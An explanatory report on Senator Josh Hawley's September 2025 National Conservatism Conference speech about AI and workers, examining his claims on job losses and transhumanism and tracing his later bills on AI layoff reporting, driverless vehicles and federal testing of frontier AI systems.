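# Josh Hawley's 2025 National Conservatism Conference speech on AI, workers and accountability

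## Where did Hawley give the speech, and who was he addressing?

On September 4, 2025, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, spoke about artificial intelligence at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. His audience included many people who worked for President Donald Trump's White House. He argued that AI, as American companies were then building it, threatened the worth and liberty of ordinary working people, and he called for new laws on jobs, personal data, child safety and the inspection of advanced AI systems. Hawley is one of Trump's closest allies in Congress, but his speech conflicted with the White House's friendly approach to the AI industry.

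### Hawley before the speech

Hawley grew up in Lexington, Missouri, studied history at Stanford and law at Yale, and clerked for Chief Justice John Roberts. He later taught law at the University of Missouri. He became the state's attorney general in January 2017 and entered the Senate two years later, after beating the Democratic incumbent, Claire McCaskill. In December 2020 he was the first senator to announce that he would object to certifying Joe Biden's election victory. He won a second term in 2024.

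Hawley's quarrel with the large technology companies predates the current AI boom. As attorney general, he subpoenaed Facebook in 2018 after the scandal over how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used its users' data. He then wrote a book against the industry, *The Tyranny of Big Tech* (2021). According to *Taking a Big Stick to Big Tech*, a review in the Claremont Review of Books, Hawley casts the companies as foes of a republican tradition that runs from Rome to the American Founders and whose last great champion was Theodore Roosevelt. Hawley wrote his undergraduate thesis on Roosevelt and takes from him a distrust of bigness and concentration. He expresses the same distrust in the 2025 speech, where he describes two decades of digital products as a transfer of power "from us to them".

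He had also worked on AI policy for at least two years. In May 2023, as the senior Republican on the Judiciary subcommittee for privacy, technology and the law, he held a hearing with its Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation*, published by his office shortly afterwards, included a principle that would have required companies to get a licence to work on generative AI models.

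By the time of the speech, Republicans held the Senate and Hawley chaired a subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism. POPVOX's *Senate Standing committee*, a roster of the Judiciary Committee, lists him as chair and Dick Durbin of Illinois as the senior Democrat. A subcommittee chair can call hearings and choose much of what they cover, including subjects the panel's name doesn't suggest, such as AI, and Hawley was already using the post this way. In August 2025, UnHerd (2025) reported, he opened an investigation into Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and asked for documents about a report that it had allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic" and "sensual" conversations with children.

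### The conference

The National Conservatism Conference, or NatCon, is a series of meetings for conservatives whose politics centre on nation, religion and family. The Edmund Burke Foundation, a Washington think tank led by the Israeli political theorist Yoram Hazony, has run it since 2019, holding meetings in London, Rome, Brussels and several American cities. Billed speakers have included Viktor Orbán and Giorgia Meloni. JD Vance, now vice president, built part of his reputation there before he held any office.

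Hawley was a regular at the conference. He spoke at the Washington meeting in July 2019, six months into his first term, on a theme close to that of his 2025 speech. In *Senator Josh Hawley's Speech at the National Conservatism Conference* (Hawley, 2019), he set "cosmopolitan elites" against what he called the great American middle.

The 2025 meeting, NatCon 5, ran from September 2 to 4 at the Westin hotel in downtown Washington, with about 1,200 people registered. It mattered because an argument that persuaded this audience had some chance of reaching the people who write policy. Speakers included budget director Russ Vought, border czar Tom Homan, and director of national intelligence Tulsi Gabbard. The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025), a staff report for a conservative news site, described a general sense of victory because people and ideas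 from earlier conferences had entered the administration. Matthew Peterson, the editor of Blaze Media, told one panel that conservatives should stop thinking like a vanguard and start thinking like the movement in power.

Most of the audience was already suspicious of AI. The populist and religious right, which makes up most of NatCon's audience, had helped return Trump to office in 2024 alongside the "tech right", the Silicon Valley investors and executives who came over to him. Rachel Bovard, a board member of the Edmund Burke Foundation, criticised the tech right in the opening speech. She said there could be no such thing as a transhuman conservatism, and advised young men of the tech right who were intrigued by gene-optimised babies to "throw away your phones and talk to more girls." Transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease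 and bounded intelligence, was also Hawley's main target two days later.

The sharpest exchange came on the first afternoon, between Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, and Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data-analysis and defence company Palantir. Earlier that day, Miller had said in a talk that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion, and that governments should shut down its development worldwide. He wanted conservatives to treat the people building it as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". Miller took the microphone to confront Sankar at a panel called "The Need for Heroism", just after Sankar, one of the panelists, had compared technology founders to the Founding Fathers.

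In *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech*, an article for The Verge, Tina Nguyen reported that Miller then said the AI industry shared virtually no ideology with national conservatism. He called its people globalist, secular and transhumanist, and said they wanted mass unemployment. Sankar agreed that Silicon Valley's secular culture had filled a "God-shaped hole" with belief in artificial general intelligence, or AGI, the industry's term for a machine that can do any mental work a person can. But he denied that AI had to lead to a transhumanist future. He called it "a uniquely American phenomenon" and a tool for enterprising Americans.

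Miller is not typical of the movement, because he has followed AI for decades and moves among researchers who study its dangers. Michael Toscano, who directs the Family First Technology Initiative, came closer to the movement's usual concerns. On the same day as Hawley's speech, he attacked the government's case for speed, which he summarised as beating China and growing the economy, as "the message … of a barren life". Unusually for a Republican gathering, he argued that the right should learn from labour unions, which had long experience of confronting technological change. In WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*, Brad Littlejohn of the conservative think tank American Compass traced this reasoning to the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who described a "double movement" in which market forces remake society and people then organise to protect themselves. Toscano wanted the administration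 to give both sides a place to negotiate, and said Trump would be remembered among the country's greatest presidents if he brought them together.

Hawley was already well placed to act on the advice about unions, and he later did. In June 2026 he spoke to the national convention of the Teamsters, a union with many truck drivers among its members. According to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026), he told them that "mega corporations" had lost their moral compass, and he promoted his bill to stop employers from dragging out contract talks.

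Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser who hosts the *WarRoom* podcast, closed the conference. He conceded that AI could have "tremendous upsides" but called it a bottomless pit whose downside nobody understood. He also said he did not want Silicon Valley making decisions for the American people, and the crowd applauded.

Nguyen's is the fullest press account of the conference's hostility to the tech industry, though it is one reporter's impression of a large event with parallel sessions. She judged that nearly half the panels dealt explicitly with technology and that nearly every speaker distrusted the industry. Littlejohn, who sympathises with the critics, counted only two breakout sessions devoted to AI itself, and found one of them wary but more nuanced than Miller's. The two counts are compatible because "technology" also includes schools, social media and censorship. Dissenters also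 spoke. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told Nguyen that one could have a reasonable discussion about making chatbots safer for children, but hardly with people whose aim was "a sort of religious war against technology and technologists." The conference was also split over Israel and the American strikes on Iran, which The Daily Signal covered as much as the dispute over AI.

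### The White House dinner

On the evening of Hawley's speech, Trump hosted a dinner for technology executives a few blocks from the Westin. Price and Megerian (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump hosts top tech CEOs, not including Elon Musk*, that officials had moved the dinner from the Rose Garden to the State Dining Room because of the weather. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, the company Hawley was investigating, sat next to the president. Altman, Tim Cook of Apple, Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also attended. Trump asked the executives how much their companies would invest in the United States. Zuckerberg and Cook each said $600 billion, Pichai said $250 billion, and Nadella said up to $80 billion a year.

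*Meet all 33 Silicon Valley power players at Trump's high-profile tech dinner* (Smith, 2025) lists everyone present, but the 33 include Trump, the first lady, political aides and several guests' partners. Also there were David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who was the administration's main link to the industry, and Sankar, whose exchange with Miller had taken place two days earlier.

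The timing made the division in Trump's coalition easy to see. Technology leaders were then pressing for a hands-off policy on AI, as Axios' *Big Tech elite lavish praise on Trump at White House dinner* (2025) noted. Trump had criticised states for holding back AI with regulation, while Hawley had defended their right to regulate it that morning. There was some caution about AI within the White House too. At a meeting on AI education that afternoon, Melania Trump called for "watchful guidance" of the technology, and she had already lobbied for a law against sexual deepfakes, which her husband signed in May.

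### The written speech and the spoken one

Hawley's speech exists in two versions, the prepared text he released and the remarks he delivered on stage. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025), a press release from September 8, quotes the prepared text. Several news reports quote the delivered remarks, and their quotations differ from the prepared text in several places. A recording of the talk is online.

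Hawley seems to have improvised some of the differences. In the written text, he asks what work will replace the lost jobs and suggests sweeping floors at a data center. UnHerd's reporter heard a second suggestion, "Mining rare earths in Greenland?", which was pointed because Trump had been pressing to acquire the island. The written text also says that AI models have trained on enough copyrighted work to fill the Library of Congress 22 times. On stage, according to Blaze Media's *'Transhumanist goals'*, Hawley added the much larger claim that the models had "ingested every published word in every language known to man already". Both UnHerd and Blaze Media report that he ended with "Let's keep it so", which is not in the prepared version.

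One difference between the written and delivered speech concerns policy. In the written text, Hawley proposed letting people sue those who violate their rights, "including those who do it using AI". Adams (2025), in *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists’ Contempt for Common People*, quoted him as naming "companies and actors and individuals who use" AI, and Blaze Media has the same phrase. So on stage he explicitly said that individual users of AI could be sued as well as companies.

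Other differences are probably mistakes in transcription. Hawley wrote that government should learn what the companies plan to "build and deploy", but Associated Press' *Trump will host top tech CEOs at a White House dinner* (2025) has "build and destroy". Adams has "common laws" where the written text has "common loves". UnHerd names Aldous Huxley, the author of *Brave New World*, as a figure in the speech. The written text instead names his brother Julian, a biologist and eugenicist, who wrote the 1957 passages that Hawley quotes. UnHerd gives the name in its own summary, not in a quotation, so that report alone doesn't show whether Hawley or the reporter made the mistake.

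The prepared text is the safer guide to what Hawley proposed, because he chose its wording and his office stood by it afterwards.

### What he proposed

The speech gives little legal detail, and the bills Hawley took up later use some terms that it does not. Product liability law lets people sue a maker or seller for harm from a defective product or a missing warning. Under strict liability, a defendant is responsible for harm even without proof of carelessness or intent. A private right of action lets individuals, not only the government, sue under a law. An AI companion is a chatbot designed to simulate friendship, romance or emotional support.

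In the prepared text Hawley sets out his proposals in four groups:

- **Work.** Every American should have the right to pursue a vocation, and most jobs should be reserved for humans. Only humans should drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts, advise on critical medical treatments or act as legal agents.
- **Data.** Congress should create property rights in specific forms of data, make companies that use the data legally liable, and fully repeal Section 230, the 1996 provision that generally protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what others post.
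- **Guardrails.** Companies should report each time they replace a worker with a machine. The government should inspect all frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Technical standards should bar harmful interactions with minors, and lawmakers should consider age verification for chatbots.
- **State law.** Until Congress acts, it should leave the states free to regulate AI. Hawley was opposing preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, which a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules had nearly brought about that summer.

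## What does the speech say AI will do to ordinary people, and is it right?

Hawley bases his proposals on a prediction that ordinary people will lose their work and then their liberty to AI if the companies now building it are left to themselves. The evidence so far supports part of what he said about work, though he exaggerated the speed and probably got the order wrong. His explanation of what drives the industry, which relies on a British biologist who died in 1975, is much weaker.

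### From Gilgamesh to a caste system

Hawley begins with the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, the Mesopotamian poem about a king who looks for a way to escape death. Gilgamesh finds a plant that restores youth, but a serpent eats it and he goes home mortal. Hawley takes the moral to be that human dignity depends on human limits, and he connects it to the Christian teaching that people are creatures and not gods. He doesn't argue for this premise, which many people in the room already believed.

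He then says that the leaders of the AI industry are on the same quest. He says only "the less cautious" admit it, while many others quietly believe it. The claim is very hard to test, because an executive who says nothing about immortality counts as a believer too. The only transhumanist he names is Julian Huxley. He quotes one living enthusiast, whom he doesn't name, as saying that AI "will save the world", a phrase from the title of a 2023 essay by the investor Marc Andreessen.

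Hawley himself asks why anyone else should care if a billionaire wants to spend his fortune trying to live forever. He answers that transhumanists despise people who live by their labour. They want to overcome common limits and weaknesses, he reasons, so they want to replace "the common", including common people. But this argument uses "common" in two senses. Death is common because it comes to everyone, including billionaires, whereas "common people" means people without special wealth or power. Someone could want to abolish death without despising workers or wanting to replace them. Hawley makes a better point in passing when he says that very expensive treatments wouldn't reach everybody.

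His argument about power is more concrete. He says that smartphones hold children's attention, that social media companies record what people click and buy, and that their algorithms turn that attention into something to sell. He concludes that AI will strengthen the companies that already do this. His claim about "every" recent innovation is too sweeping, since people also get things they value from their phones. Still, Google and Meta, which made their fortunes from advertising, are among the companies building advanced AI.

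Hawley then moves to mass unemployment, and then to "a caste system of a new and cruel type", in which genetically modified people rule over everyone else. He asserts this outcome without connecting it to AI, though he calls it "only one possible future". To make the connection, he would have to show that AI will make such modification work, that the rich will keep it for themselves, and that it will give them political power.

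Just before the caste claim, Hawley says that AI is fulfilling transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe". If so, most of his argument doesn't need the claims about motive. A company that replaces its clerks to save money harms them as much as one that does so for transhumanist reasons. The case about jobs and power is stronger without Huxley, because it doesn't depend on guesses about what executives think. Hawley does need the motive to show that executives have contempt for the common man and want to rule in his place. He also needs it for the caste claim, since somebody would have to want a genetically superior ruling class.

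Littlejohn, writing in WORLD, admired Hawley's attack on transhumanism but pointed out that a person can denounce an ideology without denouncing a technology. Hawley mostly keeps to that distinction in his proposals but is less careful in his opening, where he says AI itself threatens the common man's liberty.

### What Huxley wrote

Huxley was the first director-general of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. Hawley quotes from Huxley's five-page essay *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted 2015). The most important quotation is the phrase "a few of us", which Hawley says shows that Huxley expected an elite to lead humanity into its new existence.

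In the essay, Huxley writes that the universe is becoming conscious of itself, and that this awareness has arisen in "one tiny fragment of the universe", namely a few human beings, though it may also have arisen on other planets. He is describing how rare such awareness is, not appointing leaders. Hawley joined part of one sentence to the end of the next, which removed the contrast with the rest of the universe. The word "few" does suggest that Huxley thought most people hadn't reached this awareness yet, but it doesn't imply that they never would.

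Near the end of the essay, Huxley writes that the human species can transcend itself not only through scattered individuals but "in its entirety, as humanity." This directly contradicts Hawley's claim that Huxley "meant some men."

Several other phrases also change their meaning in the speech:

| Huxley's phrase | How Hawley uses it | What it means in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| "modern control of physical nature" | The means by which man will transcend himself | A comparison: knowledge could improve human life as science improved on our ancestors' methods |
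| "I believe in transhumanism" | Something Huxley "liked to say" | Words he hopes enough people will one day be able to say |
| "quality of people, not mere quantity" | A demand for the right sort of people | A reason to limit population growth |
| "ugly or depressing towns are immoral" | A sign that he valued beauty over working people | An example of the better surroundings that people need |

Huxley's text is an odd one for Hawley to choose as proof of contempt for common people. Huxley writes about the "Common Man", with capital letters. He says science has shown the poor that nobody need be underfed or chronically ill, and he calls the unrest that follows "beneficent". He wants to develop the abilities of ordinary men and women, and he thinks mathematics, music and painting can mean a great deal to "quite ordinary average boys and girls".

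Hawley could have made a much better case from Huxley's other work. Huxley was a eugenicist who wanted to improve the human population by influencing who had children. His 1936 lecture *Eugenics and Society* described the programme that would follow if eugenicists accepted the existing capitalist class system. Long unemployment would be "a ground for sterilization", and planners would aim for "docility and industrious submissiveness in the lower majority". That sounds very like the caste system Hawley fears, though Huxley wanted to change the class system that would lead to it. His own proposals at the end of the lecture were still ugly. Along with social reform, he called for better ways to identify "genetically inferior stocks" and for "faster reproduction of superior stocks".

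Huxley didn't give up eugenics after the war. Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, found a private note from February 1951 in which Huxley worked out what "transhumanism" should mean and wrote that "the average of humanity is not enough". He was still arguing for eugenics in the 1960s, including a scheme of artificial insemination by selected donors. This history makes "quality of people" sound worse than it does in the essay alone, even though the rest of the sentence is about numbers. In the preface to *New Bottles for New Wine*, the 1957 book that opens with the essay, Huxley says that population must be limited if man is not to become a cancer of the planet.

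So Hawley is right that Huxley ranked people by their supposed genetic worth, but he chose quotations that don't show it.

His claim that today's technologists are Huxley's heirs is only partly true. Dunér sees continuity in the wish to control human evolution, and she lists venture capitalists among the people transhumanism has inspired. But she also finds that the movement that has grown up since the 1970s rarely cites Huxley at length. Newer transhumanists care much more than he did about escaping death, and they focus on the individual, while he focused on the species. He never imagined a future in which humans were no longer organic. Hawley treats the two as a single enemy, though the comparison to Gilgamesh fits the newer transhumanists better than Huxley, and the charge of breeding a superior class fits Huxley better than most of them. Many newer transhumanists want enhancement to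 be a free personal choice, and some favour government action to keep people roughly equal as they enhance themselves. Free choice could still produce a genetic upper class if only the rich could afford enhancement, but Hawley doesn't make that argument.

### The job forecasts

The unnamed chief executive who predicted the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs is Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) gives his May 2025 forecast as roughly 50 percent of such jobs within five years. In the original Axios interview, Amodei gave a range of one to five years and said unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent.

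Hawley repeated the forecast fairly, including the word "could", but it covers only entry-level office jobs, and its time frame runs to 2030. It doesn't support his later predictions about drivers, factory workers and the staff at Wendy's, and he cited nobody else for those.

Hawley's figure of 3.5 million truckers comes from the Census Bureau, which used it in 2019 for an occupation that also includes delivery drivers and people who sell goods from their vehicles. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts about 2.2 million drivers of heavy and tractor-trailer trucks, which is closer to what most people mean by a trucker. Hawley then adds delivery drivers separately, so he counts some of them twice. He also claims that twice as many people, which would be seven million, drive for companies like Uber, but he gives no source.

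He also said self-driving vehicles would put all these people out of work "near instantly". Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Six years later, driverless taxis are common in several American cities, but people still drive most of the country's taxis and nearly all of its trucks. The technology may eventually replace most drivers, but it is spreading city by city, which gives workers and lawmakers more time than Hawley suggested.

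The evidence of harm is better for young office workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used monthly records for individual workers from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. The records run to September 2025, the month of the speech. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed work, after the researchers adjusted for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations stayed stable. The result held when they left out technology companies and jobs that people can do remotely, so a slump in the tech industry is a less likely explanation. The 16 percent is a relative decline, not the share of all entry-level jobs that disappeared, and the study can't prove that AI caused it.

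Studies from 2026 suggest that the effect is spreading, although slowly. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October, put the number of call centre workers worldwide 5.3 percent below its peak in December 2023. The firm compared each quarter since 2009 with the same quarter a year earlier and found declines in only the last eight of 70 quarters. That is a striking change after years of growth, but about 95 percent of the jobs at the peak remain, whereas Hawley described customer-service jobs as "gone".

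Some economists expect AI to help call centres in poorer countries. Emma Harrington of the University of Virginia told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when software removes language barriers. Fortune cited an older study in which automatic translation on eBay raised international exports by 17.5 percent. Easier trade in labour could protect jobs in some countries even while the worldwide total falls.

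The investment bank Goldman Sachs found that job growth had slowed since late 2022 in industries more exposed to AI automation, most clearly in Germany, Australia and the United States. 이 (2026) reported the findings in *신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다* ("New hires and call centres are at risk") for the South Korean site Newsway. Slower growth is much milder than the mass unemployment Hawley described, but it can hurt people looking for a first job. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, an Axios article from late November, suggested that AI may be slowing hiring in the American economy rather than raising unemployment. A company that stops recruiting doesn't have to lay anyone off, so monthly layoffs can stay low while graduates can't find work.

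Hawley was right to expect losses, but he expected them to reach drivers first, then factory workers, then the service sector. So far the order looks more like the reverse. The clearest losses have been among junior staff in work such as programming and customer service, not among the farmers, assembly-line workers and construction workers he holds up as the common man. That may change as robots improve, and AI systems are already far more capable than those in use during the period Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied.

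### Has Hawley turned against progress?

James Pethokoukis, who writes a newsletter in favour of faster economic growth, accused Hawley of rejecting the kind of progress he had once demanded. In *Luddite's lament* (Pethokoukis, 2025), published the day after the speech, he recalled a 2019 op-ed in which Hawley complained that American innovation had shrunk from the Moon landing to smartphones and social media. Hawley wanted inventors to cure diseases, transform travel and reach the stars. Pethokoukis replied that the technology sector had since restored America's ability to fly to space, developed a pandemic vaccine and produced AI models that might help with all of these goals.

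Hawley says in the speech that AI can make workers more productive and "multiply their labor", and that he objects to using it simply to replace them. He also compares AI with flight and nuclear power, which the country accepted but regulated. He still saw promise in medicine in February 2026, when he told Compact, a political magazine, that curing cancer was one of the most exciting possible uses of AI.

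Pethokoukis has the stronger argument on travel. Driverless cars are the largest change to road travel in decades, and Hawley wants to keep human drivers. It is also hard to separate AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them. If AI lets one paralegal do the work of two, a law firm can use the same software to take on more cases or to employ fewer paralegals. Still, the distinction has some support, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the job losses among young workers were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than assisting the worker.

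### Vocation and covenant in 2026

Hawley made a revised version of the case several times during 2026. In the Compact interview, recorded at a conference on labour and AI in Washington, he said the greatest danger was that AI would be "a tool of replacement" and not of augmentation. He argued that to be a free citizen, a person needs more than a vote every two or four years. They also need the independence that comes from meaningful, paid work, or what the Puritans described as a calling. He also gave a gentler version of the Gilgamesh argument, saying that people marry, make friends and raise children because they have limits and need each other.

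In June he gave the main speech at a gala held by American Compass, the think tank where Littlejohn works. His office's release, *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026), quotes him as saying that the country would renew or surrender its moral covenant through its decisions on AI. He told the guests that Republicans had to choose between being "the party of the boardroom" and the party of the worker, the family and the small town.

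Hawley's essay *The American Covenant's Answer to AI*, published in the religious journal *First Things*, contains much of the same language as the speech and gives the full argument. He dates the covenant to 1630, when the Puritans crossed the Atlantic on the *Arbella* under John Winthrop and pledged to live in liberty under God. Hawley sees the same promise in Lincoln's Homestead Act, which offered 160 acres to any citizen willing to work them, and in the campaign for the eight-hour day. In each case, he says, Americans shaped the economy to protect working people rather than leaving the result to the market.

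Hawley's history is selective. He contrasts the covenant with a feudal world in which princes were born to rule and peasants to work. Yet Winthrop opened the sermon most closely linked with that voyage by saying that God had made some people rich and powerful and others poor and lowly. Hawley's later examples support his argument better, because Congress and the unions did change the terms on which people worked.

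In the essay, Hawley also includes a wider range of workers among those at risk. He describes a K-shaped economy, with investors and engineers on the rising arm. He puts truck drivers on the falling arm, but also paralegals, local newspaper editors and recent college graduates, which fits the employment evidence better than his 2025 list did. He cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that about 40 percent of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI. Exposed jobs include many that AI could make easier or better paid, so the estimate isn't a forecast of job losses.

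The essay leaves out Huxley and the genetically modified rulers. Hawley now writes that AI is "not inherently anything" and that what matters is who controls it. He also says that AI, "left to itself", will choose appetite over moral liberty. This is not entirely consistent, because a tool can't choose, but he presumably means that its owners will make that choice.

Hawley rejects universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as a cure for job loss. He argues that paying a man to do nothing "degraded him", because work gives people dignity as well as wages. Supporters of a basic income could reply that it would give citizens the independence he says they need, since a worker with a guaranteed income could refuse a bad employer. Hawley would have to show that depending on the government for a cheque is worse than depending on a boss for one, but he doesn't make that comparison.

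He makes his largest concession in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (Hawley, 2026), an op-ed for The Free Press. He admits that automation in one part of the economy "might open up opportunities in others", though he calls this cold comfort to people who can't easily move or retrain. In the 2025 speech he had mocked the same idea with his line about sweeping floors at a data center. He now writes that the final stake is whether a few people will use technology to rule the rest, rather than job loss, a warning he takes from C.S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*. Employment figures can neither refute nor prove that claim.

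## Which limits did Hawley propose on replacing workers and releasing AI, and what became of them?

None of the limits Hawley proposed on replacing workers or releasing AI had become federal law by December 2026. He doesn't appear to have introduced a general bill to reserve jobs for humans. He introduced bills on reporting layoffs and inspecting advanced AI, but neither seems to have left committee. He has had more success defending state AI laws, which Congress has not overridden, though the Trump administration keeps trying to override them.

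### Jobs only humans may do

Hawley's list of work that only humans should do includes driving and making contracts. He gave no definitions or exceptions, so the list would cover a great deal if taken literally.

A ban on machine drivers would take driverless taxis off the road or put a person back behind the wheel, even in cities where the taxis have run for years. Driverless taxis might also break the rule on contracts, because the company's software accepts the passenger's request and agrees a fare with no employee involved. But a website that sells airline tickets also makes contracts this way, and American law has recognised contracts made by automated systems for about a quarter of a century. Hawley presumably wanted to stop AI systems from negotiating on their own judgement, not to close online shops, but he didn't suggest how Congress should distinguish the two.

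The ban on driverless vehicles could also lead to more deaths and injuries if those vehicles crash less often than human drivers do, as their makers claim. To defend the ban, Hawley would have to dispute that claim or argue that protecting drivers' jobs justifies the additional harm, but he did neither in the speech.

That same month he told a reporter that he was writing a bill to slow the arrival of driverless vehicles, citing safety and the jobs of people who drive for a living. The interview appears in *Lawmakers want driverless vehicle rules in transportation bill* (2025), an article posted by the office of Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat. Hawley gave no details, and there is no sign that he introduced the bill. The bill he described would have been weaker than what he proposed in the speech, because it would have slowed the technology without reserving the work for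 people.

Of the bills Hawley has backed, the *Secure Tracks Act* (2026) comes closest to reserving a job for people. Tammy Baldwin, a Democrat from Wisconsin, introduced it in March 2026 with Hawley as cosponsor. According to his office's release, *Senators Hawley and Baldwin Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), major railroads would have to send people to inspect track by eye at least twice a week. Regulators could not waive this requirement in favour of an automated system that misses defects a person would catch. The release also states, without giving a source, that automated systems can detect 26 percent of track defects.

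Railroads would also have to run a small number of automated inspections each year, so people and machines would do the job together, as Hawley says he wants with AI. But the case for the bill depends on what the machines miss, so it would weaken if they improved, unlike the speech's argument about vocation.

Hawley took a stronger position on trucks at the Teamsters convention in June 2026. Axios reported that he endorsed the union's view that Congress should bar self-driving trucks from replacing commercial drivers, and said workers needed "rights over AI in the workplace". Supporters of the technology answered that it would improve safety and help an industry short of drivers. If the shortage is real, the first driverless trucks may fill vacancies rather than replace current drivers. The union has some reason to doubt this, since higher wages can attract enough drivers to end a shortage.

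The House moved in the other direction in May, when its transportation committee released the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year highway bill with the first comprehensive federal rules for driverless trucks. According to Cannon (2026), in *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks*, published in the trade magazine Commercial Carrier Journal, the bill would require a human on board only for vehicles carrying minors, such as school buses, or hazardous materials. For the most automated trucks, the manufacturer would take on the driver's legal duties and would have to show that the truck was at least as safe as one with a human driver. The bill would also authorise $27.5 million in 2027 to train drivers and mechanics to work with the new trucks, whereas Hawley wanted to protect drivers from automation.

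Neither side has won in Congress. In November, *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026), written on behalf of the advocacy group Transportation for America, still urged lawmakers to abandon the highway bill. The administration's position is clearer. In September, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a new strategy for automated vehicles, which the department promised to pursue "at the speed of Trump" (Guthrie, 2026, *US DOT says automated vehicles will be built*).

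### Counting the jobs AI replaces

Two months after the speech, Hawley turned his proposal for reporting each replaced worker into a bill. On November 5, 2025, he and Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025). It would require every publicly traded company and federal agency to report to the Labor Department within 30 days of the end of each quarter. They would have to count:

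- people they laid off because AI had replaced or automated their work;
- people they hired because of AI;
- jobs that somebody held in the previous quarter and that they had decided not to refill because of AI;
- people they were retraining because of AI.

The department would publish the results on the Bureau of Labor Statistics website within 60 days of the quarter's end. It would have 180 days from enactment to decide which private companies must report.

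The bill requires less than Hawley proposed in the speech, because companies would report quarterly totals rather than each replacement. But it improves on his proposal by covering hiring and retraining as well as losses, so its figures could show that he was too pessimistic. The question about unfilled jobs is also useful, since AI may be reducing hiring more than it is causing layoffs. The figures would still omit jobs that a growing company never created.

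The bill's weak point is that employers would judge for themselves whether AI was the cause. Each count covers only cases "substantially due" to AI, a phrase the bill doesn't define. If an insurer's sales fell in the same quarter that it bought software to process claims, and it then dismissed 50 clerks, it could plausibly attribute all 50 dismissals to AI, or none. A company might blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway if it wanted to impress investors, or blame the economy if it was worried about its reputation. The bill has no penalty for a false or missing report.

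In *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a review of six bills on AI and work, the research organisation GovAI questioned whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Newsweek's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reported that employers voluntarily attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas. The increase could mean that AI is replacing many more people, or that more employers find AI a convenient explanation. Hawley's bill would produce fuller figures with the same ambiguity. Payroll records, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues used, don't depend on employers' stated reasons for cutting jobs.

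Hawley was less careful about uncertainty when he promoted the bill. In a joint announcement published by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2025), he said "experts" projected that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years. That matches the forecast of one chief executive, Amodei, who may have been his only source.

Other lawmakers also want better data but disagree about whether companies should have to provide it. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, describes another bill that would let companies choose whether to report and bar the government from holding a refusal against them. That would spare businesses some paperwork, but the companies replacing the most workers would have the least reason to volunteer. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reported that another bipartisan pair of senators pressed for more data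 in July 2026. Experts told Roll Call that the biggest change might be in the tasks people do at work, which a count of layoffs would not show.

Hawley and Warner's bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracker *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, and nothing suggests that it has moved since. Giella found that three states now require companies to disclose AI's part in layoffs. New York's legislature passed a broader bill that would make private employers report how AI is affecting their workforce. In August the bill's supporters were still asking Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

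### Inspecting advanced AI

Hawley devoted one sentence of the speech to inspecting frontier AI systems. Less than four weeks later, on September 29, 2025, he and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938).

The bill would apply to AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or a hundred trillion trillion. It would cover anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use, including a company that has only taken steps to begin training it. A computing threshold is easy to state but is an imperfect measure of danger, because a smaller model trained on a larger one's answers can gain much of its ability. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by a joint resolution. This would keep the decision with elected lawmakers but risk leaving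 an outdated threshold in force.

The Energy Department would have 90 days from enactment to set up a testing programme. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed for it, which could include the system's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce answers). The department would offer classified tests in which experts would attack the system as a skilled criminal or foreign government might. It would then give the developer a report on the risks.

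A developer that didn't comply could not release its system, even as free open-source software. Breaking either rule would bring a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

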